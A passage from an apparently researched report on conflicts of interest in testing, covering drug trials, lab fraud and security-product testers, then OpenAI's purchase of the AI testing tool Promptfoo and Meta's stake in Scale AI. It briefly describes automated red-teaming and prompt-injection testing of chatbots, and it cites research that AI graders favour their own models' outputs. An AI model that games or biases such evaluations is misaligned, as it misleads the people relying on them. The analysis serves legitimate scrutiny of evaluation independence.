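| Positive (38 trials) | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable (36 trials) | 11 | 3 | 22 |

Of the 51 published trials, 94% appeared positive, but the FDA judged only 51% of all 74 trials to be positive. The published results made the drugs look about a third more effective than the full set of results did. The drugs still did better than a placebo overall, so publication bias exaggerated a real benefit.

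Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals, which also favour positive results, had rejected them. But the 11 trials published as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement, are harder to blame on journals alone, because the authors chose how to present the results.

The result resembles Skreta and Veldkamp's model of ratings shopping, in which issuers hide the low ratings they get from honest agencies. Turner and colleagues could measure the effect because the FDA had a nearly complete list of the trials, but no one has an equivalent list of AI evaluations.

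### Heart trials before and after registration

Researchers register a trial by adding it to a public list and naming its main outcome in advance, so they can't easily choose the best-looking outcome later. A 1997 American law led to the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov, and many major journals later refused to publish unregistered trials.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), an American public body. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. All of the later trials had been registered before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

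Kaplan and Irvin suspect that registration made it harder to choose an outcome after seeing the results. Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If the researchers had been free to present that as the main result, the success rate might have been almost as high as before.

They also considered whether the later trials used tougher comparison treatments, which seems unlikely because about 60% of the trials in each period used a placebo. Less industry involvement doesn't fit either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some industry funding or free drugs. But better general care for heart patients may have left less room for a new treatment to help. The NHLBI also became more involved in designing and running the trials, and its staff may have been stricter than the researchers who had led earlier trials.

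Changes in what the trials measured account for little of the decline. More than half of the earlier trials measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, whereas most of the later ones counted deaths, heart attacks or other clinical events, for which a benefit may be harder to show. But even among the trials on Kaplan and Irvin's list that counted such events, 7 of 14 found a benefit before 2000 and only 1 of 21 did afterwards.

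The timing of the trials is a stronger objection to the registration theory. Funding for 18 of the 25 later trials began before 2000, when ClinicalTrials.gov opened to the public. Registration can't have influenced the original design of those trials, though it may still have limited how the researchers reported them. Kaplan and Irvin say their study can't establish the cause.

They also warn that their findings may not apply to trials sponsored by industry. *How Can the Evidence from Global Large-scale Clinical Trials for Cardiovascular Diseases* found that 30 of 55 industry-funded heart trials on the registry had positive results, compared with 7 of the 28 other trials. A trial could count as positive if it showed only that a drug was not much worse than its competitor, which is easier than showing that it was better. Registration hasn't removed the gap between industry-funded trials and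 others, perhaps because a company can still register a trial designed to succeed.

*Adherence to the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors' (ICMJE) prospective registration* covered more fields of medicine and also found favourable results less often in registered trials (251 of 390, or 64%) than in unregistered ones (31 of 35, or 89%). Researchers who don't register may be less careful in other ways, so registration may not account for the whole difference.

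### Sponsors and the CROs they hire

Almost none of this evidence is specific to contract research organisations (CROs). Lundh and colleagues compared trials by who paid for them, not who ran them, and Lenzer noted in 2008 that little was known about whether trials run by CROs had the same bias. CROs must have worked on many of the industry trials in these studies, but that doesn't show that they caused the bias. If a CRO followed a biased protocol and handed over accurate data, the published result would still favour the sponsor.

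To measure a CRO's own effect, researchers would need to compare trials that a company ran itself with similar trials that it outsourced, and to account for companies outsourcing some kinds of trial more than others.

The arguments about CROs' incentives resemble those about credit rating agencies. Thomas Bodenheimer, a physician quoted by Pharmaceutical Executive, warned that commercial CROs "will fail if they offend their funding sources". Kevin Schulman of the Duke institute told Lenzer that CROs are independent partly because they don't rely on any one client, and that they need a reputation for good research to survive. The institute had insisted on publishing a negative result against one sponsor's wishes, and the sponsor sued it.

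Quintiles, then the largest commercial CRO, advertised that it would "help customers prove the value of their products". The company said Lenzer had taken the phrase out of context and that its customers wanted objective data. An advertisement is weak evidence of what happens in a trial, but it suggests what the company thought clients wanted to hear.

Critics have also questioned the quality of CROs' work. CenterWatch's *NEJM Takes Shots at CROs* describes a 2007 *New England Journal of Medicine* article in which Miriam Shuchman complained of high staff turnover and too much attention to billable hours. Doug Peddicord, who led the CROs' trade association, replied that he knew of no research showing that inspectors found more problems at CROs than at universities. Shuchman herself cited a 2006 Tufts University report which found that projects managed by CROs had fewer delays and no loss of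 quality. This is some reassurance that CROs carry out trials carefully, but it doesn't address whether the trials' research questions are fair.

A sponsor also has some influence because it can choose who runs a trial. Pfizer held talks with the National Institutes of Health, the American government's medical research agency, before a $100 million safety study of its painkiller celecoxib. The study's lead researcher, Steve Nissen, told Lenzer that the agency "wanted very badly" to do it. Pfizer instead gave the work to Nissen's group at the Cleveland Clinic and wouldn't explain why, though its reasons may have been legitimate.

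AI evaluators often design their own tests, so they have more control over method than a contract research organization that follows a client's protocol. The evidence on trial sponsors is therefore most relevant to AI when the developer decides what the evaluator will test or which results it may publish.

### Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories

In at least one case, a contractor invented results. Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), near Chicago, tested drugs and chemicals on animals for manufacturers, which used its reports to get their products approved. According to Rosner and Markowitz's *"Ashamed" to Put His Name to It* (2023), IBT was the largest private laboratory in the United States and did 35% to 40% of all private laboratory testing. Rosner and Markowitz have been expert witnesses in lawsuits against Monsanto, IBT's largest customer, but their account draws heavily on company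 documents and sworn testimony.

In 1969 Monsanto hired IBT to test polychlorinated biphenyls (PCBs), a group of industrial chemicals, on rats for two years. Wild rats got into the laboratory and mixed with the test animals, dead rats decomposed in their cages, and staff replaced dead animals with live ones without recording it, all of which made reliable results impossible. Philip Smith, an assistant toxicologist, testified that he had watched his superior, Paul Wright, make up body weights "out of his head" to fill gaps in the records.

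Wright had worked for Monsanto before he joined IBT in 1970, and he returned to Monsanto in 1972. In 1975 IBT sent Monsanto a draft that described one PCB product as "slightly tumorigenic". A Monsanto manager asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and IBT agreed.

The fraud began to emerge in 1976, when the FDA found inconsistent data in one of IBT's studies. Papers in the record of a US Senate hearing show that inspectors spent six days at the laboratory that April. In 1977 IBT's president told Monsanto that he guessed some of its work amounted to fraud. Monsanto promoted Wright that year and later paid $1.4 million for his legal defence. In October 1983 a Chicago court convicted Wright and two other former IBT officials of fraud over tests, including those of Monsanto's antibacterial chemical TCC.

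It isn't clear how much of the fabrication was meant to please clients. FDA inspectors found strong evidence that Monsanto had known about inaccuracies in one report before submitting it to the government. But the indictment accused the IBT officials of defrauding clients, and in some cases the laboratory seems instead to have cut corners on work it couldn't do properly. Gujarat's pollution auditors similarly made up readings when plants paid them too little for a real audit.

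Regulators had approved some pesticides based on IBT's data, and many of these needed lengthy retesting. The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* reported after the verdict that other laboratories had since found the products in the case to be safe. Some of IBT's conclusions may therefore have been right, but its clients and regulators couldn't have known that from its reports.

The scandal led to detailed rules for laboratories. The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice took effect in June 1979, according to RQA's *USA Population Safety at Risk*. The US Environmental Protection Agency issued its own less than two weeks after the convictions, covering laboratory management, animal care, test documentation and data handling (EPA 1983). These rules make it harder to fabricate data like a rat's weight, because an inspector can ask for the original record, but they offer much less protection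 when the data are real and a client asks for a gentler conclusion.

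## Case histories from security testing

Software and security vendors have dealt with outside testers since at least the 1980s. Little statistical research exists on these testers, so most of the evidence is individual cases described by journalists and the people involved. But the cases include events that are rare among rating agencies and trial contractors, such as the sale of a testing firm to a large vendor.

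### Dan Geer and the report on Microsoft

In 2000 the security consultancy @stake took over the L0pht, a group of Boston hackers who had told Congress that they could bring down the internet within minutes. In Decipher's *Nothing's Going to Last Forever* (2025), an oral history of the group, former members recall hoping that @stake would let them do research full time. One of them, Chris Wysopal, recalled that almost nobody paid for research then. @stake presumably had to fund research with investors' money and consulting fees, and Microsoft was one of its clients.

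On 24 September 2003 a trade association released a report on the security risks of Microsoft's dominance. Its lead author was Dan Geer, @stake's chief technology officer. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that because so many computers ran Windows, a single virus could spread to nearly all of them, and that organisations should buy from a wider range of suppliers. Geer told reporters that he worked for @stake but that the opinions were his own. The next day @stake announced that he had left the company.

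@stake said that the report didn't match its views. *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003) reports that Wysopal, by then the company's director of research and development, agreed with some of the report's points but objected to their framing. @stake and Microsoft both denied that Microsoft had asked for the dismissal. But an anonymous @stake official said that Geer should have known Microsoft was a client, and called the dismissal a matter of "ethics and respect for clients".

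@stake said that it didn't know about the report until it was published on Wednesday, but also that Geer's last day was Tuesday. If both statements were true, @stake couldn't have dismissed him because of the report. Geer pointed out the contradiction in an interview, *Security Expert Geer Sounds Off on Dismissal* (Fisher, 2003). He said that he had often made similar arguments while at @stake, and that nobody would ever know whether Microsoft was involved. He also suggested that a powerful client might not need to make a phone call to influence such a decision.

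The contradiction makes @stake's account less believable, but it isn't evidence that Microsoft intervened. The anonymous official's explanation could be true even if Microsoft did nothing, because a firm can dismiss an employee to protect a client relationship without hearing from the client.

Geer had also asked nine academics to sign the report, and all declined. He said they had found it "too hot for their position" and were worried about their funding. One of them, Avi Rubin of Johns Hopkins University, gave a different reason. Rubin was an expert witness in a lawsuit against Microsoft at the time and thought signing would be unwise.

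The dismissal didn't change Geer's report, which was already public. The report also wasn't an @stake test, so the case is not evidence about the firm's judgement or methods. Any effect of the dismissal was probably on what other employees were willing to publish later.

@stake's security advisories, which were public notices about flaws in particular products, provide a rough way to check whether its employees became more cautious after the dismissal. CVE, a public catalogue of software flaws, lists 78 of these advisories, most with a date in their reference code. By those dates, @stake issued 23 in the year before the dismissal and 14 in the year after. The drop is consistent with more caution, but the number had always varied a lot, with only nine in all of 2002. @stake was also losing researchers, and the catalogue's list may be incomplete.

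### Symantec's purchase of @stake

Symantec, a large seller of security software, announced in September 2004 that it was buying @stake. *Symantec Buys Security Consulting Pioneer @stake* (Fisher, 2004) reported that almost all the L0pht's members had already left. Many former employees said they had left because the firm had become too corporate, or because they had mixed feelings about working for big vendors such as Microsoft. @stake had therefore lost much of what made it unusual while it was still independent.

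Symantec said it wanted to keep as many of @stake's 115 remaining employees as it could and planned to move them into its global services business. *Symantec Completes @stake Acquisition*, the company's announcement as carried by Help Net Security, described what the consultants would add to Symantec's consulting business. Dave Aitel, a former @stake consultant who ran a rival firm, didn't expect the staff to notice much difference, except perhaps better benefits.

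The last @stake advisory in the CVE catalogue has a date code of 28 September 2004, 12 days after Symantec announced that it was buying the company. Some of the researchers may have gone on publishing under Symantec's name, so the end of the series doesn't prove that the research stopped. The purchase also made @stake's existing advisories harder for the public to find. @stake had kept them together on its website, but according to CVE, they have had no central location since then.

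Symantec also discontinued L0phtCrack, a program the L0pht had written to find weak passwords. Companies used it to check their own security, though criminals also used it to break in. Symantec first stopped selling it outside the United States and Canada because of export controls, then withdrew it completely in March 2006. The company told customers that the program didn't fit its plans, according to eWeek (2006).

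Symantec's purchase affected publication, one of the three things a tie can change. There is no sign that Symantec asked anyone to soften a finding. It had little need to, because a buyer that wants consultants can let their public work lapse by giving them other things to do. The same could happen when AI developers buy testing firms.

### A magazine with the same owners as a product it tested

Virus Bulletin is a better test of whether an owner's interests must distort results. Jan Hruska and Peter Lammer, the founders of the British anti-virus company Sophos, helped to found Virus Bulletin, a magazine that tested anti-virus products, in 1989. The magazine started out in Sophos's headquarters, but Hruska and Lammer own it, and Sophos didn't. They therefore had a financial interest in both the tester and one of the products.

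Virus Bulletin and Sophos shared owners. Moody's had a weaker tie of this kind to some of the companies it rated, and Kedia and colleagues found that it gave higher ratings to companies in which its large shareholders had invested. If shared owners always bias a tester, Virus Bulletin should have favoured Sophos.

The magazine's main award, the VB100, goes to products that detect every virus in a set known to be spreading and raise no false alarms. Virus Bulletin's *Advisory board* states that the magazine isn't biased towards any vendor and that its consulting editors and advisers help protect its independence. At least one of those advisers, Righard Zwienenberg, works for ESET, a competitor of Sophos.

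Individual reviewers also had ties to Sophos. Hawes (2007) began *Sophos Enterprise Security*, a review for the magazine, with what he called a confession that he had spent five years testing products at Sophos. His review was broadly favourable, but he found parts of the software confusing. When he ran it from a disc that was a few months old, it missed a virus, which then shut the software down. With an update from December, it detected everything he tried. Hawes was right to disclose his old job, but readers still couldn't tell whether a reviewer without that history would have been harsher.

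In 2004, Virus Bulletin removed an unfair mark against Sophos. Its comparison of products for Windows NT had recorded that Sophos missed one virus sample, but *Errata* (2004) explained that the sample was defective because a virus had infected the file three times. The magazine had published the mark in the first place, and the same notice gave a VB100 award to a rival product, Alwil's AVAST!, after a second test, so the correction is weak evidence of favouritism.

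*The (testing) world turned upside down* (Harley, 2017) described Virus Bulletin as "mostly" independent despite its shared origins with Sophos. Harley worked for ESET, so he had a commercial reason to complain if the tests favoured Sophos. But ESET had won more than 70 VB100 awards by 2012, so it also benefited from the award's good reputation.

None of this shows that Virus Bulletin favoured Sophos. It is only weak evidence that the magazine was fair, because nobody seems to have compared Sophos's results in the magazine's tests with its results at laboratories that had no tie to the company. Such a study could compare results before and after the founders' sale of Sophos. Virus Bulletin's *Sophos bought up by investment firm* (2010) reported that the founders and another investor were handing over control of the company. If the magazine had been favouring Sophos, the company's results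 there should have worsened relative to its results elsewhere once the founders had less to gain.

If the tests were fair, their design may be part of the reason. The VB100 is a pass or fail award based on known viruses, and Harley explains that such tests show only small differences between products, so favouring Sophos would have gained its founders little. After a test, vendors can also usually examine the samples they missed and dispute them, so a competitor could catch a false result. The magazine needed competitors to keep submitting products, and they could have stopped if they thought the tests were unfair.

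Virus Bulletin is therefore a possible exception to the view that ownership ruins testing. Few AI evaluations have the same protections. A verdict on catastrophic risk doesn't come with a list of samples that rivals can check, and a developer that bought an evaluator might not care if competitors stopped using the evaluator.

### Licences that forbid published tests

A vendor can also control publication through its software licence, even if it has no tie to the tester. Some licences forbid customers to publish test results without the vendor's permission. Such a term is often called a DeWitt clause, after David DeWitt, a computer scientist whose database benchmark in the early 1980s made Oracle's product look slow. A laboratory that buys the software must accept the licence, so publishing a bad result without permission would break the contract even if the result is correct.

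The clause has the strongest effect if the vendor can see the result before deciding whether to allow publication. Suppose many honest laboratories test a product that stops 80% of attacks, and their scores vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. If the vendor allows publication only of scores above 80%, the published scores will average about 83%. Bond issuers select results in the same way when they shop for ratings, but the vendor doesn't have to commission the tests.

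Harley noted that vendors had begun refusing to license their products to certain testers and accusing testers of piracy if they obtained the software some other way. He suggested that a tester could instead report the refusal and let readers draw their own conclusions. This works only if most vendors take part; otherwise, readers will see a refusal as normal.

Some vendors oppose these restrictions. Sophos has asked the industry to drop "arbitrary and excessive restrictions" on comparative tests and on publishing factual results, though this wording still allows some limits. Vendors have reason to worry, because a careless test can damage a good product's reputation and a correction may reach few of the people who saw the original result.

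### CrowdStrike and NSS Labs

The risk of a careless test was central to the dispute between NSS Labs, a testing firm in Texas, and CrowdStrike, which sells a security product called Falcon. NSS planned to include Falcon in a comparison of products that protect individual computers. SecurityWeek's *CrowdStrike Sues NSS Labs to Prevent Publication of Test Results* (2017) reports that CrowdStrike sued on 10 February 2017 and asked a federal court in Delaware to stop publication, that the court refused on 13 February, and that NSS published the next day.

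Falcon scored 74.17%, and NSS gave it a "caution" rating. SecurityWeek compared Falcon's score with those of three other products that used similarly new methods, all of which scored above 99%.

CrowdStrike argued that the test was incomplete and that NSS had obtained the software illegally. The first complaint had some merit. A contributor to a security mailing list, Security Admin (NetSec) (2017), in *Crowdstrike fails NSS Advanced Endpoint Protection Group Test*, quoted NSS admitting that Falcon's final rating might have been different if the test had been completed. Harley also explains that modern security products have several layers of protection, so a tester who switches some of them off, or never gives them a chance to work, will make the product look weaker than it is. Testing a whole product is expensive, so testers often test only part of it.

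In September 2018, NSS sued CrowdStrike, Symantec, ESET and the Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), an industry body whose members include both vendors and testers. It accused them of agreeing to boycott its tests. NSS also objected to a draft AMTSO standard that would have required testers to tell vendors in advance how they would test. SearchSecurity reports that NSS compared this to giving vendors the answers before an exam. That objection is reasonable, because a dishonest vendor could tune its product to the test, but vendors could reasonably reply that advance notice lets them point out errors before a wrong result becomes public.

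NSS and CrowdStrike settled in May 2019 on confidential terms. As part of the settlement, NSS withdrew its 2017 result for Falcon and, according to Dark Reading's *NSS Labs Admits Its Test of CrowdStrike Falcon Was 'Inaccurate'* (2019), conceded that the result was wrong. In a statement published by SearchSecurity, CrowdStrike said only that the two companies had resolved their lawsuits. In December, NSS dropped its case against the remaining defendants but remained free to sue again (NSS Labs, 2019).

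The withdrawal would normally be good evidence that the test was flawed, and NSS's early admission also suggests it was. But a small testing firm facing two years of legal bills might have withdrawn a sound result to end the dispute. Outsiders can't tell how much each reason contributed, because the settlement is secret.

CrowdStrike couldn't stop NSS from publishing its test result for Falcon, but the lawsuit led NSS to retract it. NSS took no direction from CrowdStrike about how to test Falcon or what to conclude, so the lawsuit can't have biased the original score. It could have made other testers more careful, more timid or both.

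The argument over who sets the test methods continues. In *Transparency wars*, the abstract of a talk for Virus Bulletin's October 2026 conference, Zwienenberg and Corrons wrote that vendors often fund supposedly independent tests and influence what they cover. They argued that this creates predictable pressure even when everyone acts in good faith. Both work for vendors, and Corrons chairs AMTSO, so they were criticising a system in which their own employers take part.

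### Vendors that left MITRE's evaluations

A vendor that dislikes a voluntary test can decline to take part. MITRE, an American non-profit, has evaluated vendors' security products against real attackers' techniques since 2019. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not participate that year. SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks confirmed on 12 September that they were also withdrawing (Infosecurity Magazine, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test*, 2025).

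Others had left before them. Techzine counted 30 participants in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Among those that stayed were Sophos, ESET and CrowdStrike, which had gone to court over NSS's test.

The vendors that left said they needed their engineers for other work. SentinelOne (2025) praised MITRE and said it was prioritizing its own products. Palo Alto Networks said much the same, and pointed out that its product had detected every attack technique in the previous two rounds. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* broadly accepted this explanation but also mentioned market conditions.

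The explanation may be true, since preparing for the evaluation takes a lot of engineering time. But a vendor with a perfect score also has little to gain from another round and could lose a useful marketing claim. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that vendors who boast of 100% are probably showing only part of their results, using unrealistic settings or treating the exercise as a competition. If buyers agreed, the test would have been less useful to vendors even if they expected to do well.

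The 2025 round went ahead with the remaining 11 vendors. The withdrawals didn't change any result MITRE published, but they left buyers without new results for three of the best-known products.

A tester that loses participants may also change its methods to win them back. Techzine reported that MITRE had plans to reverse the decline. Reducing the time vendors need to prepare would be harmless, but making the test easier to pass would not. MITRE still ran an evaluation after losing 19 of its 30 participants over three years. An AI evaluator with only five developers would find such losses much harder to accept, so it has more reason to make concessions before any developer leaves.

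### The cases that outsiders never hear about

@stake dismissed an executive after he criticised a client, and a testing firm withdrew a published result to settle a lawsuit. These well-documented cases show that such things happen in security testing. They can't show how often, because journalists don't write about the many tests that vendors accept without complaint.

The cases that reach the press are also unusual because the test findings became public. Geer's report and NSS's score for Falcon were both public before or during the conflicts. If a vendor persuades a tester to drop a bad result quietly, there is no report to dispute, and the press usually doesn't cover it.

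Suppose vendors try to influence 100 out of 1,000 tests. In 80 of these, the tester gives in and the result is never published. In the other 20, the tester refuses, and the press reports half of those disputes. Someone who follows the news would learn only of those ten refusals, and might conclude either that vendors constantly bully testers or that testers nearly always resist. Both conclusions would be wrong, since vendors left 900 tests alone and succeeded in 80 of the other 100.

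Virus Bulletin is a useful case partly because its tie to Sophos is interesting even without a scandal. Choosing cases by the tie rather than the outcome allows testers that behaved well to be counted. A proper estimate would need a list of all testers with a certain kind of tie and all the tests they started, including unpublished ones. Turner and colleagues could do this for antidepressants because the drug regulator had such a list. In security testing, much of the information is in private contracts, and even a dispute that reaches court can end in a confidential settlement.

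## AI testing firms bought and evaluators hired by developers

On 9 March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was buying Promptfoo, a start-up that makes a tool companies use to test their AI products. The purchase made OpenAI the owner of a tool that tests both its own models and its rivals'. Both companies made public promises about the tool's future. Much of its code is public, so outsiders can check whether the companies have kept some of those promises.

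### What Promptfoo does

Promptfoo mainly tests products that companies build on top of an AI model, such as a customer service chatbot. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026), the user writes a file listing the messages to send, the answers to expect and the rules for scoring. The software sends the messages to one or more models, records the replies, and either scores them against fixed rules or has another AI model grade them. Running the same file again after an update shows whether the product has got worse.

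The software can also do red teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Suppose a retailer wants to know whether its chatbot would give out other customers' addresses. Promptfoo writes messages a thief might send and tries them on the chatbot. If one works, the software analyses why and uses the analysis to write a better attack. It also tests for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the AI will read.

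Ian Webster started Promptfoo in his spare time while leading a team that built AI features at Discord, a chat service. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that he had found ordinary security scanners useless for these features. He released the tool as open source and founded a company around it with Michael D'Angelo in 2024.

Promptfoo's founders, Webster and D'Angelo, wrote in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that by the time of the sale more than 350,000 programmers had used the tool and 130,000 used it each month. The company had grown to 23 people. The founders also wrote that teams at more than a quarter of the Fortune 500 relied on the tool, but The Next Web reports that just over 30 of those companies, or about 6% of the Fortune 500, were running the paid version in July 2025. Promptfoo's website also listed teams at Anthropic and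 Google among its users.

Neither OpenAI nor Promptfoo disclosed the acquisition price. *OpenAI to Acquire AI Security Startup Promptfoo* (Kovacs) cites a valuation of $86 million for Promptfoo after investors put in $18.4 million in July 2025.

### The promises

OpenAI (2026) planned to build Promptfoo's technology into Frontier, its platform for companies to run AI agents, which are programs that carry out office tasks on their own. Frontier would include security tests as a standard feature and keep records that companies could use to prove they had run them. OpenAI also promised to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source version.

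Webster and D'Angelo told customers that service and support would continue and Promptfoo would still work with models from many companies. On Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, D'Angelo added that the code would stay public under the same licence and the team would keep releasing new versions.

These promises had no end date, and neither company named anyone outside OpenAI who could enforce them. OpenAI also did not promise to stay out of Promptfoo's decisions about which tests to write or how to score the results.

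### What had happened by December 2026

The deal seems to have closed within a week. Promptfoo told users in a notice dated 16 March that it had joined OpenAI, but neither company appears to have announced the closing separately.

As of April, OpenAI had kept Promptfoo's code under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell it. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists a new version dated 28 May. Promptfoo's *Release Notes* used to summarise each month's work, but in July the latest summary was still January's. The sale may not be the reason, since the February summary would have been due at about the time the sale was announced. The full list of changes is still public.

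Promptfoo also still supports models from OpenAI's competitors. By 21 November, Promptfoo's guide to testing Anthropic's models, *Anthropic*, included Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released less than two weeks earlier. If OpenAI wanted to make the tool less useful for testing rivals' models, delaying support for new ones would be an easy way to do it.

The outcome of the plan for Frontier is less clear. OpenAI's *Red teaming* describes a managed service for large companies, called OpenAI Red Teaming, and directs everyone else to Promptfoo. It doesn't say whether the service is built on Promptfoo or whether it is part of Frontier.

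In June, OpenAI announced that it would close Evals, its own testing service on its website, and recommended Promptfoo as the replacement (OpenAI, 2026). Under the timetable in OpenAI's *Deprecations*, users could no longer change their tests after 31 October, and the service would shut down on 30 November. *OpenAI Evals Shutdown* (Gonzales, 2026) advised programmers on what to move first. They had to rebuild their tests by hand, and OpenAI warned that some scores might not match the old ones.

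Evals could also test other companies' models, according to OpenAI's *Evaluate external models*. In February, a programmer who wanted to compare models could choose between OpenAI's tool and one from an independent firm. By December only the second tool was left, and OpenAI owned it. Programmers have less choice as a result, but OpenAI is far from having a monopoly because other companies make similar tools.

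Changes to the tests are the hardest to check. Some tests run on the user's own computer, and anyone can compare their code from before and after the sale. But according to Promptfoo's *Data Handling and Privacy*, other tests normally run only on the company's servers, including those for harmful content and bias and one for prompt injection hidden in outside material. The MIT licence lets somebody else take over the public code if OpenAI neglects it, but it doesn't give users the tests on the servers.

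A researcher could save replies from several companies' models and score them with both an old and a new version of Promptfoo, using the tests that run locally. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

### The case against OpenAI owning the tool

TinyFish, an AI company, argued in its newsletter that programmers had trusted Promptfoo because nobody owned it, and that OpenAI's incentives would outlast its promises. It pointed out that OpenAI had announced no separation between the staff working on the open-source tool and those working on its paid platform. TinyFish accepted that users could copy the code and start again, but doubted that the project's 248 contributors and large corporate users would follow them.

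The choice of grader is a more specific worry. TinyFish noted that Promptfoo's default grader for red teaming already ran on GPT-5, an OpenAI model. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) found that some language models rate their own writing more highly than human judges do. It studied summaries of news articles, so the effect may differ when a model decides whether a reply is unsafe.

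Even a small bias could change which model a customer buys. Suppose a bank tests two models, and OpenAI's gives unsafe replies to 10% of attacks and a competitor's to 9%. If the grader overlooks one in five of the OpenAI model's unsafe replies, the bank will measure 8% for that model and conclude that it is safer. The bank could find the mistake only by reading the replies itself.

This could have happened before the purchase, without anyone at OpenAI intending it. But an independent Promptfoo would have had a commercial reason to fix the problem once it learned of it, because its customers wanted accurate comparisons. OpenAI has that reason too, but it also gains sales if the problem remains. Users can choose a different grader, including one of Anthropic's models, although many never change default settings.

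Critics can also point to the data Promptfoo receives. A user who hasn't connected their own AI account sends Promptfoo a description of the product being tested, the attacks and the product's replies for its servers to grade. If the product runs on Claude or Gemini, a company that OpenAI owns is collecting examples of how a competitor's model fails. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has used these examples to compete. Users can avoid sending this material by connecting their own accounts and running only local tests, or by paying for a version that runs entirely on their own network.

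One commenter on Hacker News worried that people who build on Claude or Gemini would lose their independent testing tool. Promptfoo still supports new Claude models, so they haven't lost the tool, but it is no longer independent of OpenAI. It could also gradually become worse for them, without any of the promises being broken, if OpenAI put its best new attacks into Frontier and added them to the public version months later.

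### The reply that built-in tests find more flaws

The best defence of the purchase is that many companies would otherwise do very little testing. A test that comes with the platform takes less effort than one a company has to choose, buy and set up. Webster and D'Angelo argued that OpenAI would give them more resources and access to research on the models, so that customers could catch problems earlier.

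Suppose 1,000 companies each build an AI agent with one serious flaw. If 200 of them use a separate tool that catches 90% of flaws, they will find 180. If the tests come with the platform and 800 companies run them, even a tool that catches only 60% will find 480.

This argument is convincing for flaws that both OpenAI and its customers want to fix. Frontier's first customers included Uber and the insurer State Farm, and OpenAI would probably lose business if its agents leaked those companies' data. But the argument doesn't apply when a company is testing models to decide whether to buy from OpenAI. That company needs an accurate comparison, and OpenAI, which owns the testing tool, has a financial interest in the result.

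The record so far is better than the critics feared, but it covers only nine months and the things that are easiest to see from outside. Symantec stopped selling L0phtCrack more than a year after it bought @stake, so nine months is too short to rule out a similar outcome.

### Meta's stake in Scale AI

An earlier deal affected customers much faster. In June 2025, Meta paid about $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's AI work but stayed on Scale's board. Scale hires people to write and rate the examples developers use to train their models. It also runs leaderboards that rank many developers' models on questions it keeps private so that nobody can train a model on the answers.

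Within days of Meta's investment in Scale, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. Google had expected to pay Scale about $200 million that year. OpenAI also ended its work with Scale, but it told Bloomberg it had started doing so before the deal, so Meta's investment can't be the whole reason. Scale said it would remain independent and protect its customers' data.

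Google had good reason to worry even if it believed Scale. A developer that orders training data reveals what it is trying to teach its next model, and may also send examples from models it hasn't released. Google's departure fits the prediction that competitors will leave a tester to avoid showing a rival their unreleased products. However, Google was paying Scale for training data, so its departure doesn't show that it distrusted the leaderboards.

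Developers couldn't leave the leaderboards as easily, because Scale can test any model that is on sale. Meta's stake carried no voting rights, but it could still influence Scale, as a client's fee could. Moody's gave higher ratings to companies in which its large shareholders had invested. Nobody seems to have shown that Scale favoured Meta. A researcher could compare how Meta's models ranked on Scale's leaderboards and on other organisations' leaderboards before and after June 2025. But because Scale's questions are private, outsiders couldn't tell whether any difference came from bias or from the tests measuring different things.

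The reactions to the two deals probably differ because Scale's customers had to share more information than Promptfoo's do. To use Scale's service, Google had to give it information about Google's plans. Programmers at a rival of OpenAI can run much of Promptfoo on their own computers and share very little. A developer that buys an evaluator with access to unreleased models should expect the evaluator's other customers to react more as Google did.

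### Testing products that closed after a developer hired their makers

OpenAI and Anthropic have also made acqui-hires. In April 2025 TechCrunch reported that OpenAI had hired the team behind Context.ai, which made software for evaluating and analysing AI models. Context.ai planned to wind down its products afterwards.

Anthropic made a similar deal that August. It hired the three founders of Humanloop and most of their small team but did not buy the company's software or other assets, according to TechCrunch. Humanloop's customers had used its platform to manage and evaluate their AI products. The company had already told them it was closing, and the platform shut down in September.

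These closures forced customers to move to another tool, but they didn't bias anyone's test results. Customers who chose a tool from another small company ran the same risk again. A start-up may also close because it is running out of money, in which case the product would have ended anyway and hiring the team saves some jobs. Context.ai and Humanloop hadn't published enough about their finances for outsiders to tell whether this was why they closed.

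Promptfoo has lasted longer than either of them, perhaps because OpenAI bought the company as well as hiring its people. OpenAI also had a use for the product in Frontier. A tool the buyer doesn't need is more likely to be shut down, even if the buyer values the team.

### Tools for customers and judges of developers

Promptfoo, Context.ai and Humanloop made tools for companies that build on AI, whereas METR and Apollo Research judge the developers themselves. A retailer that uses Promptfoo chooses the tests, sees every reply and can repeat the test with another tool. People who rely on METR's assessment of an unreleased model can't do any of that, so ownership by a developer would do far more harm to an organisation like METR than to a toolmaker like Promptfoo.

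No developer is known to have bought an organisation whose main job is to judge developers' safety. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce were still separate organisations in November 2026, when OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named them among the outside assessors that would work inside the company.

A developer would gain little by buying an evaluator. Critics give little weight to a developer's verdicts on its own models, and they would soon give no more to those of an evaluator it owned. A nonprofit such as METR would also be awkward to buy, because it has no shareholders to sell it. But a developer could still absorb an evaluator by hiring its staff, even unintentionally, if it simply hired the best testers it could find.

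### Paul Christiano and OpenAI's board

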